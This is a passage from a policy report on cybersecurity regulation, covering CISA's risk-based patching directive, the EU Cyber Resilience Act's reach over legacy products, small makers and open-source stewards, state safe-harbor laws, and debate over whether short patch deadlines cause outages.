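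Agencies also had to check whether anyone had already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the recommended steps. Staff first copy the machine's memory, because restarting it would destroy that evidence, then install the patch, and produce a report within 72 hours of the listing.

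CISA can't give the same order to a hospital or a town. It can reach some private companies through government contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services, is making matching rules mandatory by December 7. Those services also have private customers, who should benefit without doing anything. A small utility that runs its own equipment won't benefit. The failure of the EPA's water rule shows that regulators need clear legal authority to order utilities to act.

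### Products already in use

Product rules do least for the old equipment that most needs protection. The table assumes that owners replace equipment at a steady rate and that every new purchase after December 2027 complies with the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Life of the product | Share covered by December 2030 | When half are covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 75% | End of 2029 |
| 10 years | 30% | End of 2032 |
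| 15 years | 20% | Mid-2035 |
| 25 years | 12% | Mid-2040 |

The European Commission proposed the Act in September 2022, so even the first column starts more than five years later. An adaptation buffer of eight months is far too short for a government to write and apply a law like this. CISA's June order, by contrast, takes full effect in six months, because the agency already had the power to issue it.

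Defenders of product rules can reply that a duty to support products for their expected life would limit the glut of unsupported software that Simonovich expects. If a utility will probably use a controller for 15 years, the maker should plan to patch it for about that long. The five-year minimum only rules out very short support periods.

Makers may argue that their products have a shorter expected life, and they have an incentive to stop supporting models sold before the deadline. Governments could ask a company that ends support to hand over the source code so that another party, such as a public patching service, can take over. Until then, owners of old equipment need compensating controls, which only a mandate on operators can require.

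The Act's reporting duty does cover products already sold. A utility may therefore learn sooner that attackers are using a flaw in its controller, even if the maker never releases a patch.

### Small makers and volunteers

Compliance costs fall hardest on small makers. If testing and paperwork cost $50,000, a company that sells 500 units has to add $100 to the price of each, while one that sells 500,000 has to add 10 cents. Some small makers may leave the market, and their customers would lose support for products they already own.

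*The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), by the security vendor Greenbone, cites an industry survey in which 66 percent of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act more than a year before the deadline. The Act gives small companies some relief, such as exempting them from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

The final text of the Act mostly exempts volunteers, who had worried that it would make them responsible for software they give away. It doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. Organizations that steadily support open-source programs for commercial use, which probably include the PHP Foundation, count as *stewards*. They need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, stewards will start reporting exploited flaws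 once their duties apply.

Under the Act, a company that puts an open-source component in its product remains responsible for the whole product. It must report any flaw it finds in the component to the maintainers and share any fix it writes. This should reduce the free riding that Varian described, since companies will have to contribute some of the work they now leave to others. It could also send a small team of maintainers many more reports, and the Act provides no funding to review them.

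The Product Liability Directive has a similar exemption for non-commercial open-source software. A person injured by a product that contains such software can still sue the company that sold the product.

### Safe harbors and the risk of box-ticking

A *safe harbor* protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defense against lawsuits over data breaches if they have a written security program based on a recognized standard. Since September 2025, Texas has protected businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages if they have a suitable program. The smallest businesses need only basic measures, such as password rules and staff training.

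Safe harbors can make firms invest more than liability alone would. Suppose a firm expects to lose $40,000 a year to lawsuits, and a security program costing $25,000 would halve that. The program saves only $20,000, so the firm doesn't buy it. If the law also fully protects firms with the program from lawsuits, the program saves $40,000 and the firm buys it. The victims of the remaining breaches get no compensation, though there are half as many of them.

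Once a firm qualifies for legal protection by meeting a security standard, it has less reason to do anything further. If the standard requires a written policy, the firm may write one and leave its server unpatched. A standard that takes five years to revise could also protect firms against lawsuits long after AI has made their defenses inadequate.

Measuring results instead of paperwork helps, but firms can manipulate results too. Sistany proposes that makers report the share of identified flaws that they fixed before release. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and its maker finds all of them and fixes 60, scoring 60 percent. A rival with the same product searches less thoroughly, finds 50 and fixes 45. It scores 90 percent but ships 55 flaws instead of 40. Sistany therefore wants makers to publish how thoroughly they searched along with the score.

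Liability may also tempt companies not to scan their code with AI, because a list of known, unfixed flaws is useful evidence for anyone who sues. A well-designed safe harbor would remove that incentive by protecting companies only if they search regularly and fix serious flaws within a set time. Neither the Ohio nor the Texas law is that specific, and there is little evidence on how much either has changed what companies do.

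### Whether deadlines cause failures

A deadline can force an administrator to install a patch before anyone has found its defects. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) call the new federal timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and worry that people will mistake them for a schedule every organization should follow. If courts made that mistake, a clinic that took two weeks to test a patch might look negligent.

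CISA responds that agencies will have to hurry less often overall. At one large agency it studied, only 1 percent of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. An agency can also meet a deadline by disconnecting a machine while it tests the patch.

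Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep up. CISA's October listings give his view some support. Besides the PHP flaws, CISA listed four others in mid-October with the same three-day limit, and Palo Alto Networks did not expect to release one of its fixed versions until the day after the listing.

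The flaws that agencies may now leave for later also pose a risk. The order concentrates on machines that outsiders can reach. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) reports CISA's reasoning that intruders usually move around inside a network using stolen passwords and poor settings, not software flaws. That was a fair description of attacks when exploits took skill to write. If AI makes exploits easy to write, intruders inside a network could start using the flaws that agencies had set aside, and CISA would have to shorten those deadlines too.

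Only one of the November failures was linked to a security patch, and it occurred on a classified NSA network that CISA's deadlines don't cover. The outages therefore don't settle whether a three-day patching deadline is too short.
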